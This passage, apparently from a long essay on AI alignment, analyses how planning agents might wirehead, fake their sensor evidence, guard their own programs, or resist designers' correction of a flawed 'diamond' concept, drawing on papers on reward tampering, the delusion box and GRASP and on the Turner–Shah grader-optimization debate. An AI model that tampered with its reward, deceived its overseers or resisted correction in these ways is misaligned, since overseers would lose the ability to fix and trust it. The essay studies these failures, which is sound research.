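In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes uses his moon-lover to explain why an agent that judges plans by its present values would not deceive itself. Suppose a supervillain threatens to blow up the moon. The moon-lover could try to make themselves believe that "the moon" is a white paper disc they have taped to the ceiling, where it would be safe. But changing one's own beliefs is complicated, so the moon-lover would first need a plan. They would judge that plan while still believing that the moon is a large rock in space, so they would see that the plan does nothing to save it.

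People do deceive themselves, though. Someone who values harmony among their friends may avoid every argument, even ones that would settle a quarrel. Under stress, people also replace a goal they care about with an easier version of it.

Some of this is classification error. If a person's concept of harmony means only that nobody is arguing, avoiding arguments gets them what they value. Retreating under stress looks more like self-steering, but people seldom plan it, and Byrnes's argument covers only self-deception that an agent would have to plan. Human values also change without a plan, because the brain keeps adjusting them in response to good and bad experiences. A comforting belief can gain appeal this way. Unplanned change should be less common in Byrnes's proposal, where the designers edit the AI's values once and then mostly leave them alone, though the mechanism that lets useful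 intermediate steps regain value would still change them.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers an agent whose values keep changing because a simple process adjusts them to match a reward signal whenever the reward is a surprise. He argues that even this agent would not necessarily want the signal itself, because its values attach to things in its world model, such as candy or friendship, and the reward signal is only one more thing that may appear there. A child learns early that candy brings reward, and may learn much later that certain brain signals go with the same reward. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so the process makes no adjustment and the brain signals gain no value.

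He expects such an agent to develop a *weak* wireheading drive sooner than a *strong* one. An agent with a weak drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a strong drive cares only about reward. As a precaution, he suggests finding the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing its value at neutral.

The diamond agent could need a similar precaution. If the designers meant to select "diamond" but selected "my diamond concept is active", the agent's present concept would respond very strongly to a future in which the agent had rewired itself. Current-concept evaluation would then favour the rewiring.

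### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what idealized agents would do if they could control their own senses. Each agent's observations pass through a *delusion box*, which leaves them unchanged at first but which the agent can program to replace them with any others. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its observations so far. No computer could run AIXI, but it indicates what a perfect planner would do with a given goal.

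Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ mainly in what they try to maximize. In a second stage, they also let the environment rewrite the agent's program:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box | What it does if its program can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Shows itself the highest reward forever | Guards its own program |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations | Finds safety and uses the box, or pursues the goal without it |
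| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something predictable | Guards its own program, but using the box blinds it |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Avoids relying on it | Keeps exploring, more cautiously |

The reward-seeking agent's observations include a reward between 0 and 1, and it can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 would start by the time it was two-thirds sure the box exists.

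The goal-seeking agent sounds more like a diamond planner, but its goal is defined by what it observes, such as seeing a full vault. It can therefore meet that goal faster by showing itself a full vault than by filling one.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for a box that shows it only what it has programmed the box to show. Every possible environment with a box in it would produce the same display, so the agent couldn't rule any of them out. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best design for a general AI. But it would have no particular reason to make diamonds, or anything else its designers wanted.

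#### Why the reward-seeking agent guards its program

Ring and Orseau worked this out for a simple case. The agent either keeps its original program, which sets the box to show a reward of 1, or turns into a "simpleton", which takes the same action every time and makes the box show 0. The agent therefore gets its full reward exactly when its program is intact.

An agent whose only goal is survival gets a utility of 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise. This utility always equals the reward-seeking agent's reward, so the two agents behave identically. The reward-seeking agent no longer gains anything from the task its designers gave it. It can still lose its ability to run the box, but nothing else, so it uses all its intelligence to protect that ability.

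The argument assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works, and that it can fake its reward and still see the rest of the world, including any threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder time, because they have to replace the observations that would warn them of danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They present their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", since not all of them have rigorous proofs.

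### Agents that have no reason to tamper

The agents that use the box all have goals about what they observe. As Everitt and Hutter (2016) recount in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Hibbard (2012) proposed giving an agent a utility function that rates the state of the world instead. A chess program would then value a won position on the board rather than a sensor reading that indicates a win. This is current-concept evaluation with a handwritten function in place of a learned concept. Everitt and Hutter find Hibbard's argument convincing because the reward signal doesn't appear in what the agent maximizes. But the designers have to translate the goal into a function themselves, which a learned concept would spare them.

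Dewey (2011) proposed that the agent should learn the function. It starts with many candidate utility functions and updates their probabilities as it makes observations. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone bringing someone a sandwich. The drone doesn't know whether the person is at home or at work, so it doesn't know which delivery to value until it learns where they are. In symbols, such an agent picks the action a that maximizes

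Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h),

where h is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations and u is a candidate utility function.

The probabilities P(u | h) are the ones the agent would have *after* history h, so the agent can still gain from tampering with its evidence. Suppose the person's home is easier to reach, and the drone can make its own location tracker report that the person is there. If the updating rule accepts that report as evidence, the drone can make the easy delivery count as the right one. Dewey's proposal defines how the agent chooses, but whether the agent tampers depends on the updating rule its designers give it.

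#### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter tried to rule out such tampering without making designers list every forbidden action. Their agent uses rewards to learn what its principal wants, and its model accounts for the possibility that it could alter the sensor that reports those rewards.

In their chess example, the agent is two-thirds sure that its principal wants it to win and one-third sure that its principal wants it to lose. A loss is worth −1 if the principal wants a win and 1 if the principal wants a loss. Keeping a neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only a principal who wanted a loss would reward one, so after reading the rigged sensor, the agent would be certain that losing was right. An agent that uses those later beliefs to evaluate the plan gives it a value of 1 and chooses it.

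Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent consider only *consistency-preserving* actions. For each state s that an action might lead to, the agent asks two questions:

- How likely is each reward r to appear on the sensor?
- How likely would each r be if the sensor were honest, given the agent's present beliefs about what the principal wants?

If the answers differ for any possible state, the agent must not take the action. After a deliberate loss, an honest sensor would report −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. A rigged sensor would always report 1, so the agent has to reject the plan that rigs it. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but its value is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent keeps playing.

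They prove that, for every action the agent may take, its value reduces to

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵤ P(u) u(s).

P(u) is what the agent believes *before* it acts, so the agent can't raise an action's value by changing its beliefs afterwards. It can still learn from what it observes. For example, deciding to look in the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk in it, but seeing milk there should.

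In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent's rule allowed only states in which the sensor was accurate.

The proof has several limits:

- It covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for future work.
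- The agent's two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensor is honest. The designers could arrange this by showing the agent a few situations in which they know that nobody has tampered with the sensor. In the simulation, two were enough.
- The agent must have at least one action that passes the test.
- The result removes the *incentive* to tamper. The agent could still break its sensor by accident, and someone else could rig it.

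It also concerns false evidence, not agents that change their own programs, which Everitt and Hutter leave to a companion paper.

#### Combining the remedies

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. For the diamond agent, the first corresponds to rewiring the concept and the second to faking the evidence.

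The paper analyses agents with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which quantities affect which others and what the agent is trying to maximize. The diagrams show when tampering is an *instrumental goal*, something the agent pursues because it leads to more reward. The paper describes design principles that keep each kind of tampering from being an instrumental goal, and finds that combining them can do this for both kinds.

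The four plans in the table show that the diamond agent would need to apply its present concept to the predicted contents of the vault, which gives both rewiring and the photograph a score of 0. If it applied its present concept to predicted camera images instead, rewiring would still score 0 but the photograph would score 500. If it applied its future concept to the predicted contents of the vault, the photograph would score 0 but rewiring would score 1,000.

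The drawback of scoring plans with the present concept is that it gives the agent a reason to protect that concept from its designers. Suppose the concept still counts liemonds, and the designers want to correct it. The agent predicts that after the correction it would buy forty diamonds, an outcome worth 40 points under its present concept. If it prevents the correction, it can build the liemond factory and get 200 points.

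Everitt and Hutter notice a similar problem with a simpler version of their own agent. An agent that always acted on its present beliefs about what its principal wants would try to keep its future self from learning anything different, and in the extreme case would remove its own ability to learn. Their restricted agent avoids this because it aims at what it will later believe its principal wants. The restriction stops it from choosing what that later belief will be.

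### Planning with impossible states

All of this assumes that the planner scores the outcome its world model predicts for the plan, but some planners score something else while they search. Gradient-based planning, which forecasts each state from the one before, becomes slow and unstable over long plans, and the planner easily gets stuck when it has to move away from the goal before approaching it.

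One solution is to let the planner adjust the intermediate states directly, along with the actions. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, call these *virtual states*. In the basic version, the planner fixes the real starting state s₀, sets the final state equal to the goal, and adjusts everything in between to minimize

Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖².

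Here F(sₜ, aₜ) is the world model's prediction of the next state, so each term measures how far a virtual state is from that prediction. If the sum reaches zero, the world model predicts that the actions lead all the way to the goal. Until then, the plan contains jumps that no action could produce. Allowing these jumps helps the search because the planner can work on every step at once and pass through impossible plans on its way to a possible one.

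Suppose the diamond agent plans like this and sets its final virtual state to a vault holding 1,000 diamonds. The concept outputs 1,000 before the planner has found a single useful action. If the planner used that output as the plan's score, S(p) would be 1,000. A proper forecast from the real starting state might show an empty vault, in which case C(M(p)) would be 0. The whole difference would be self-steering, since the concept hasn't changed and nobody has tampered with the camera.

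Psenka and colleagues found two ways that minimizing the jumps can fail to prevent this. The search can settle on a route that is still impossible, such as a straight line through a wall. It can also find tiny changes to a virtual state that cause errors in the world model's predictions, so the jumps can become very small even though the actions achieve nothing. In one demonstration, they took states far from the goal and moved each one slightly along the gradient. The world model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal from each altered state in one step without doing anything. Adversarial images exploit the same weakness, but here the planner's own search produces the changes.

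#### How GRASP handles this

An obvious remedy is to stop the planner from using the gradients that tell it how to alter a state. But Psenka and colleagues prove that this has a price. If a differentiable objective ignores how the world model's forecasts depend on the states it starts from, then the best plans by that objective can't all be ones the world model considers possible. Their planner, GRASP, accepts an imperfect objective and corrects for it separately. It minimizes

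Σₜ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + γ Σₜ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − g‖²,

where g is the goal, γ is a weight, and the bar means that the planner treats the state as fixed when it works out how to improve the plan. It can still move a state toward the forecast from the previous step. It can no longer alter a state in order to change the forecast that follows from it.

The second sum pulls every forecast toward the goal. Without it, the planner would tend to settle on whatever route its current actions already produce. GRASP also adds random noise to the virtual states, which helps the search escape routes through walls. At regular intervals, it replaces the virtual states with a full forecast from the real starting state and improves the actions on that forecast.

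GRASP still follows gradients for the actions. *GRASP*, a poster by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, explains that training thoroughly covers the possible values of the few numbers in an action, but only a small fraction of the possible combinations of the many numbers in a state.

Psenka and colleagues removed parts of the planner to see which ones mattered. On PushT, with a goal 40 steps away, the results were:

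| Version of the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 59.0% |
| Without noise | 54.8% |
| Allowed to follow state gradients | 46.6% |
| Without full forecasts from the real start | 1.6% |

Blocking the state gradients helped, but the planner was almost useless without the full forecasts. An earlier planner that optimizes states and actions directly scored 15%. The cross-entropy method scored 61.4% at this distance, slightly better than GRASP. At 80 steps it fell to 2.8%, compared with 10.4% for GRASP.

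These success rates come from inside the learned world model. They show that GRASP finds plans that are possible according to the world model, but those plans may not work in reality because the model's forecasts may be wrong.

The diamond agent's designers could use the same check. Before the agent acts, it would forecast the chosen plan from its real starting state, and they would score only that forecast. The plan with the imaginary vault would then score 0. But if the planner ran this check only at the end, it might have spent the entire search on plans that score 0.

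### Can language models raise an activation on request?

Whether an agent could steer its own concept while thinking about a plan depends partly on how much control it has over its activations. Researchers have recently tested this control in language models by choosing a concept and asking the model to activate it more or less strongly. These experiments test whether models can do this but don't show that they have a motive to, because none of the models was using the concept to choose plans or tried to raise it unprompted.

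Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked several Claude models, up to Opus 4.1, to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". For comparison, he also told them not to think about the word. He had found a pattern of activity for each word by asking the model to talk about it and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then measured how closely the model's activity during copying matched that pattern.

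Every model activated the word's pattern more strongly when told to think about the word than when told not to. Most still activated it somewhat when told not to think about the word. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the final layer, where the network selects its next word, so the model could represent the concept without it affecting the text.

Lindsey got very similar results when he replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model that it would be rewarded if it thought about aquariums. This version comes closest to the planner's situation, but the prompt still specified what to think about. Sentences that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative way had much less effect, or none.

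Other experiments show the same ability. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and patterns for "orange" and "fruits" became active. When researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying, "nine" appeared and then "seven". Telling Claude not to think about something activated the concept less than telling it to think about it, but much more than never mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, reports that "damn" sometimes appears when the suppression fails.

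*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the result to a model that also processes images. While the model described a photograph of one thing, researchers told it either to imagine something else or not to think about that other thing. In much of the second half of the network, the instruction to imagine activated 95–99% of concepts more strongly than the instruction not to think about them.

#### Learning from a score

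Raising an activation is harder for a model if nobody tells it what the activation represents. *Neurofeedback* experiments test this by showing the model a score computed from its own activity, as researchers do with people in brain scanners.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models example sentences with labels that came from the models' own activations. The models then shifted their activations toward a requested label. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the models might not need access to their activations to do this. If the sentences with one label are all about helping people, the model can write another sentence about helping people, and its activations will shift toward that label.

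Aoki and colleagues made the model repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed it only a score after each turn. In the sentiment tests, the activation for "positive" tended to rise whether the score rewarded positive activity, rewarded negative activity or was random. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets.

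*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations more directly. The study used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. When models could write their own sentences, one moved its score by 24 points and another by 11, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But these two models could move other models' scores by about as much. They had learned which sentences moved the scores, and there was no sign that access to their own activations gave them an advantage.

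With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, the difference between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it was 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points after 30 turns. Baldelli and colleagues compared these sessions with sessions that used random scores, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. Telling the two models with the larger effects how their scores were computed made no difference.

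The contrast with Lindsey's results may come from the kind of activation involved. Anthropic found that Claude could readily control patterns linked to particular words but had trouble with others. If this explains the contrast, a "diamond" activation would be easy to control. A planner built from a language model might raise it just by thinking about diamonds while considering a plan. If this added 10 points only to plans that mention a jeweller, the planner could choose a jeweller with 35 diamonds over a mine with 40.

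## Would a planner look for flaws in its own concept?

Under the flawed "diamond" concept described earlier, a cloudy film covered in tiny prisms scores three times as high as an ordinary diamond. The flaw does no harm if the agent never thinks of the film, so the danger depends partly on which options the agent considers. People disagree about whether an intelligent agent would seek out such flaws, avoid them, or find them by accident.

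Alex Turner thinks that an agent that values diamonds would try to avoid flaws in its own concept of a diamond. He makes the case most fully in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022). The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah replied that the kind of agent Turner recommends has much the same problem as the kind he warns against.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

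Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner calls him value-child. Or she could make him care about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner calls him evaluation-child.

The two boys might behave alike at first. But as evaluation-child gets smarter, he can look for anything that would earn a high evaluation, whether or not it involves hard work. Perhaps his mother overrates any plan that involves the attractive gym teacher. To make sure that he works hard, she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of, since he needs only one that she badly overrates. Value-child has no use for a plan that merely sounds like hard work, because he values the work itself.

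A *grader* is a procedure that assigns scores to proposed plans. Turner calls evaluation-child's way of thinking *grader optimization*. A grader-optimizer's main or only aim is a high score from the grader. Merely using a grader doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer. A person who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have fun. They would be a grader-optimizer if their only goal were to find the plan they would rate as most fun.

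Evaluation-child can score every plan with a model of his mother's current judgment, without tampering with anything, and still choose the plan that the model overrates most. Current-concept evaluation therefore doesn't solve this problem.

Turner thinks caring about evaluations of diamonds is much worse than having a slightly unusual taste in diamonds. One person obsessed with diamonds might prefer pink stones, and another might prefer white. Turner expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an AI that cared only about evaluations of diamonds would not. But pink and white diamonds are both diamonds by anybody's standard. Someone who sincerely loved diamonds but counted liemonds as diamonds might fill the world with liemonds.

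### The argument from reflection

Turner's argument has four steps:

1. A value is an influence on decisions, which he calls a *shard*. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as planning to get candy when they are hungry and low on sugar. If they stopped salivating at the word "candy", they would still value candy.
2. Values steer the search for plans, but the search does not maximize them. The candy shard gets the person to look for candy. Nothing in the person looks for whatever would make the candy shard fire most strongly, which might have nothing to do with candy.
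3. Choosing what to think about next is also a decision, so values steer it too. A *reflective* agent can predict where a line of thought will lead, as a writer can guess whether five more minutes on a paragraph would improve it.
4. An agent that values diamonds can predict that looking for ways to fool itself would produce few diamonds, so it thinks about something else.

Suppose the diamond agent has a day to plan. It could improve its method for growing diamonds, which its world model predicts will lead to 60 stones, or it could search every plan it can imagine for the one with the highest score. The winning plan might score a million, but the agent predicts that it would be some trick that produces no diamonds. It therefore gives the search a score of zero and works on its method, even though it would give the trick a million points if it considered it.

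Turner's example of a trick is a plan that involves imagining a very persuasive superintelligence in detail. An agent that imagined this might be convinced that the plan was wonderful. A reflective agent would expect this and avoid imagining the superintelligence.

He doesn't expect such an agent to escape the optimizer's curse entirely. If he considers three research directions and is grumpy while thinking about the second, he may pass over it even if it's the best. But he expects errors like this to be small, because the plans people usually consider don't exploit their worst flaws.

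### Is Turner's own planner a grader-optimizer?

Turner sketched a planner for an agent like value-child in a few lines of code:

- Start with a plan to do nothing, forecast its consequences, and note how strongly the diamond shard responds.
- Generate five possible changes to the plan.
- Forecast the changed plans, and accept a change if the diamond shard responds more strongly than before.
- Keep going until no change helps, and carry out the plan.

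(The code actually forecasts the old plan each time instead of the changed one, which is evidently a slip.)

In an exchange below the essay, Shah said that this looked like the kind of ordinary planner he had expected Turner to reject. The code generates changes, keeps those that raise the diamond shard's response, and does nothing else. He asked why it was not a grader-optimizer, with the diamond shard as the grader.

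Turner answered with a comparison to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Each step reduces the network's error, but calling the lowest possible error the method's goal would be misleading, because the method usually doesn't reach it. In his example, training a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to imitate a larger model can reduce its error further than training it directly, so direct training can't have found the minimum. He argued that a planner that makes local improvements likewise behaves very differently from one that picks the highest-scoring of all possible plans.

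This is true, but it gives little protection. A planner that accepts every change that raises its score can reach a flaw without searching all possible plans, as long as a series of small improvements leads there. The gradient-based planners described earlier also work by local improvement, and they did find errors in their world models. But they could not reflect on their own search, so they show what Turner's code might do without the reflection he has in mind.

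Shah also asked what would turn the code into a grader-optimizer. Turner's first answer was to replace the diamond shard with one that responds to the output of a separate diamond grader. Shah replied that both versions choose plans using a model's predictions. The first predicts the number of diamonds, and the second predicts the grader's output. The search is equally strong in both, so the difference must come from how well each model detects deceptive plans. Even the second version might work if the grader could evaluate plans carefully and reject any likely to trick it.

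Turner then added that the source of the plans would also have to change. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different ones, because their past concerns have trained their imaginations. An agent whose training rewarded it for high grades would have learned a lot about the grader and might suggest studying how the grader works. An agent whose training rewarded it for diamonds would think of ways to make diamonds. On this view, one cannot replace an agent's evaluator and expect the rest of the agent to stay the same.

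Shah didn't dispute most of this, but he thought it moved the argument to how the agent was trained. If value-child is safe because of how his mother raised him, one has to explain how she gave him exactly the right values. She might have produced "almost-value-child", who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

Late in the exchange, Turner guessed how the two of them would rate the difficulties:

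| Task | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Get an agent to optimize the chosen grader | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get an agent to have the chosen values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choose a grader that leads to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Choose values that lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of the difference between the two kinds of agent. Shah said that without one he couldn't tell which step of the argument he disagreed with.

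### A liemond is a success

Byrnes thought that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never learn and have to judge an enormous range of plans. But a complicated grader that compared each plan with a billion remembered patterns and averaged the results would work just as well if it lost a few of those patterns, much as a person can lose one candy habit and still value candy.

He also thought that Turner was judging the two designs from different points of view. Suppose Byrnes tries to build an AI that wants diamonds as he understands them. If it wants diamonds as *it* understands them, it may find something that fits its idea of a diamond but not his. Byrnes would see this as exploiting a loophole, while the AI would see it as a brilliant new way to make diamonds. If he gives the AI a grader instead, the grader's concept of a diamond can differ from his in the same way. The designer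 and the AI are in conflict in both cases, but the conflict is easier to overlook when the AI pursues its own values, because the designer's point of view is then left out.

After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing. He clarified that a grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only goal is the grader's output, not any agent that contains a grader. This answers the complaint about simple graders but doesn't remove the gap between the designer's idea of a diamond and the AI's.

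Another reader asked what happens when the agent's world model is very good, but the diamond shard and the designers differ on whether an outcome contains diamonds. The liemond factory is such a case. The agent builds it because it wants diamonds, and doesn't need to care about its own evaluations or want to fool anyone.

Turner considers a similar objection, that from a human's point of view the agent is searching for cases where its values give a higher score than the human's would. He asks whether a child who likes mocha is searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. The child isn't, and the liemond agent isn't searching for disagreement either. But a search can find disagreement without looking for it. If liemonds are much easier to make than diamonds, the plans that score highest under the agent's concept will mostly be plans for liemonds.

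One commenter on an earlier essay of Turner's separated two claims that are easy to confuse:

- The agent carries out plans that its own evaluation rates highly.
- The agent's *goal* is to have its evaluation rate plans highly.

The commenter thought the first claim was almost true by definition, since it amounts to saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. The second claim describes a hedonist, who would be happy to feel good about a terrible plan. Turner replied that he found nothing to disagree with and wasn't arguing against the first claim.

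The answer therefore depends on whether the planner maximizes the concept's response. If it does, it will tend to find whatever gets the strongest response, including liemonds, even if the agent doesn't care about evaluations. If the concept only influences a process that generates a few sensible plans, the planner may never come across the worst flaws, but one of those plans could easily involve a liemond.

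### Would a more capable agent search harder?

When Turner has something to do, he usually considers at most three plans, and most of his effort goes into thinking of them. Shah didn't find the small number reassuring in itself, because three plans can be very heavily optimized if a powerful process generates them. One therefore has to know how the agent came up with them.

Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, pointed out that people fairly often invent or join cults and crazy ideologies, even though they consider few plans. Turner replied that most such cases involve someone else who has optimized an idea to win people over, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. Dai also made a point that is harder to answer, which is that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to do as much searching as the society does. It would then have far more thoughts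 than one person, so even a small risk per thought could add up.

In a comment on Turner's essay, one reader argued that value-child would not stay as Turner describes him. In the reader's example, a pandemic closes his school, and he spends a year on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never scolds him. His habits of hard work depended on classrooms and deadlines, so they no longer apply. A clever child would work out what those habits were for, make "working hard" an explicit goal, and plan for it. The reader expected a mature AI to do this with all its values, and eventually to combine them into a single measure to maximize, which might be very different from the values it started with. For example, a kind person who believes in not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend may adopt a theory that says to maximize happiness, and then decide that the rule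 against killing was only a rough guide.

Another reader disputed this. Few kind children grow up to abandon their kindness for a theory, and many adults who profess a theory still make decisions much as before. Adopting an explicit goal is also a decision, so a person's existing habits have to favour it. In this reader's view, the mind has no separate planner that could take over from its values. A language model can write out a plan one word at a time without a planning module, and people plan similarly, with each thought prompting the next.

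The first reader replied with the example of someone who agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. They never picture the night in detail, so nothing triggers their dislike of spiders until they wake with one on their nose. Someone who *knows* they dislike spiders can check the plan for spiders in advance. The other reader agreed that people can learn to make such checks, but thought a check would change nothing unless something in the person still objected to spiders.

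The two readers eventually agreed that their dispute came from different ideas of how minds plan. One imagined a general search process that can take on any goal, and the other imagined a large network of habits with no clear division between planning and wanting.

Turner anticipated part of this objection in an imagined conversation with Nate Soares. His imaginary Soares suggests that getting smarter means considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that values diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that made it fool itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. It would still have to keep its successors aligned, but he expects it to be better placed to do that than people are. This answer depends on whether the agent would recognize that it had been fooled.

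### Testing the argument against each error

#### Foreseeable prediction errors

Suppose the agent has kept records of its earlier searches. When it compared a million plans, the winning plan was forecast to produce 500 diamonds on average but produced 20. When it compared a hundred plans and tested the best few, the winner was forecast to produce 80 and produced 60. An agent that values diamonds will prefer the shorter search with tests, because it can count the diamonds each method produced. It doesn't need to know which forecast will be wrong next time, only that long searches tend to find plans with bad forecasts.

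The agent is less safe from errors it has no reason to expect. A commenter, tailcalled, imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience and deciding that brain surgery would make him less easily distracted. He asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake. He claimed only that value-child, unlike evaluation-child, isn't looking for mistakes. This difference affects how often the agent errs but doesn't limit how bad an error can be.

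#### Self-tampering

Current-concept evaluation already leads the agent to reject plans to rewire its concept. The argument from reflection extends this reasoning to how the agent thinks. If the agent knows that some way of imagining the future raises the activation of its "diamond" concept without leading to diamonds, it has a reason to stop thinking that way.

This works only for self-steering the agent can notice. An agent can plan with impossible states without deciding to deceive anyone, and it has to know that its planner does this before it can correct it. Turner also grants that an agent's values may work against each other. Someone who wants a gold-plated laptop may dwell on how the purchase would help the economy, which wins over the part of them that wants to help people. He thinks this is what people usually call motivated reasoning, and expects it to disappear once an agent is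 smart enough to reach some settlement among its values.

#### Classification errors

Now suppose that all the plans in the agent's records were for liemonds. The hundred-plan searches delivered 60 liemonds and the million-plan searches delivered 500. The agent inspects the stones, and every one fits its concept of a diamond. According to its records, the longer search works better, so reflection would lead the agent to search *harder*. The agent would also approve a research programme to make liemonds more cheaply.

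The argument from reflection therefore doesn't cover this error by itself. The agent uses the same concept to choose a plan, to judge the result, and to decide which ways of thinking are worthwhile. A mistake in the concept biases all three in the same direction.

Shah gave a less extreme example, in which an AI that values diamonds finds a way to use less energy, but the new process leaves impurities in the stones. The AI runs fleets of factories, so even a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot. It has to think hard about how impure a stone can be before it is no longer a diamond, and its search for efficiency keeps producing stones near that limit. Turner answered that an agent with values may stumble on errors in its idea of a diamond but wants to avoid them, while a grader-optimizer seeks them out. Shah asked what standard would make them errors. If the agent has no standard apart from its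 present concept, the concept can't be wrong from the agent's point of view.

#### When other information helps

An agent could have such a standard. In a comment Turner quotes in the essay, Vivek Hebbar described an agent that treats its evaluations as estimates of an ideal standard it can't consult directly. This agent can reason that a wide search for the highest estimate will probably find something the ideal standard would rate poorly, so it doesn't do that search. It will also replace its way of evaluating plans if it finds a better approximation to the ideal.

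Doubt alone may not stop the agent from making liemonds. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that liemonds are what its designers meant by "diamonds". The liemond factory is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 diamonds on average and the jeweller's stock is worth 40, so the agent builds the factory. But if it can give up two diamonds to ask the designers, asking first is worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 − 2 = 118 diamonds on average, so it asks, just as it would test the graphite press before buying it.

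The agent asks only because it wants what its designers meant and has some reason to doubt that liemonds qualify. That reason could be a second concept that doesn't respond to liemonds, or a prediction that a jeweller would throw them away.

Turner does not think people work as Hebbar describes. He thinks that behind their values there are only more shards, not an ideal standard. An agent with many shards might still hesitate over liemonds if another of its values, such as honesty toward customers, counted against them. But that value would have to outweigh 200 apparent diamonds, and it would help only with lookalikes that happened to conflict with it.

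### Which kind of planner would retargeting create?

Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search would require designers to change the search's goal and leave the rest of the system alone. Turner's critics have in mind a planner whose goal can be changed separately in this way. Turner thinks an agent's values and its ways of coming up with plans develop together, which would make it much less clear that anyone could replace one without disturbing the other.

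If Turner is right about minds in general, designers may not find a search process they can retarget. If he is wrong and they do find one, his reassurance mostly doesn't apply to the retargeted search. He argued that an agent with a history of making diamonds would tend to think of plans for making diamonds. A retargeted search would have no such history with its new goal. It would go through whatever plans its earlier training had taught it to generate and choose among them based on the response of a concept that had never guided a search.

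Turner himself warns against treating a value this way. He is fairly confident that his brain computes no measure of candy that would lead to a future with candy in it if maximized as hard as possible. Although he really does like candy, he expects that maximizing his candy shard's response would turn up some strange input that activates it. The same would presumably be true of an AI's "diamond" concept.

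A retargeted planner need not be evaluation-child, though. If the designers aim it at diamonds in the predicted world, rather than at the future activation of its "diamond" concept, it would not seek high activations as such. It could also be reflective, because a general-purpose search can work on the problem of how to search. If it used "diamond" to judge the answers to that problem, it would have reason to test its forecasts and avoid tricks. The designers would have to make the goal govern the agent's choices about its own thinking as well as about the outside world. Even then, the planner would have no reason to avoid liemonds.

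Byrnes's moon-lover is closer to the kind of agent Turner describes. Its value function also rates thoughts about what to think next, and its design doesn't require it to compare every possible plan. But if the designers set every value except "human flourishing" to zero, they would remove values that might have made the AI hesitate over a strange plan that scored highly on its concept of flourishing.

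## Cases that are hard to assign to one error

The graphite press and the liemond factory were easy to diagnose because the diamond agent has a world model that makes a detailed forecast and a separate concept that scores it. Engineers don't always build planners that way. Even when they do, some failures fit two of the definitions or none.

### A forecast that is true but too vague

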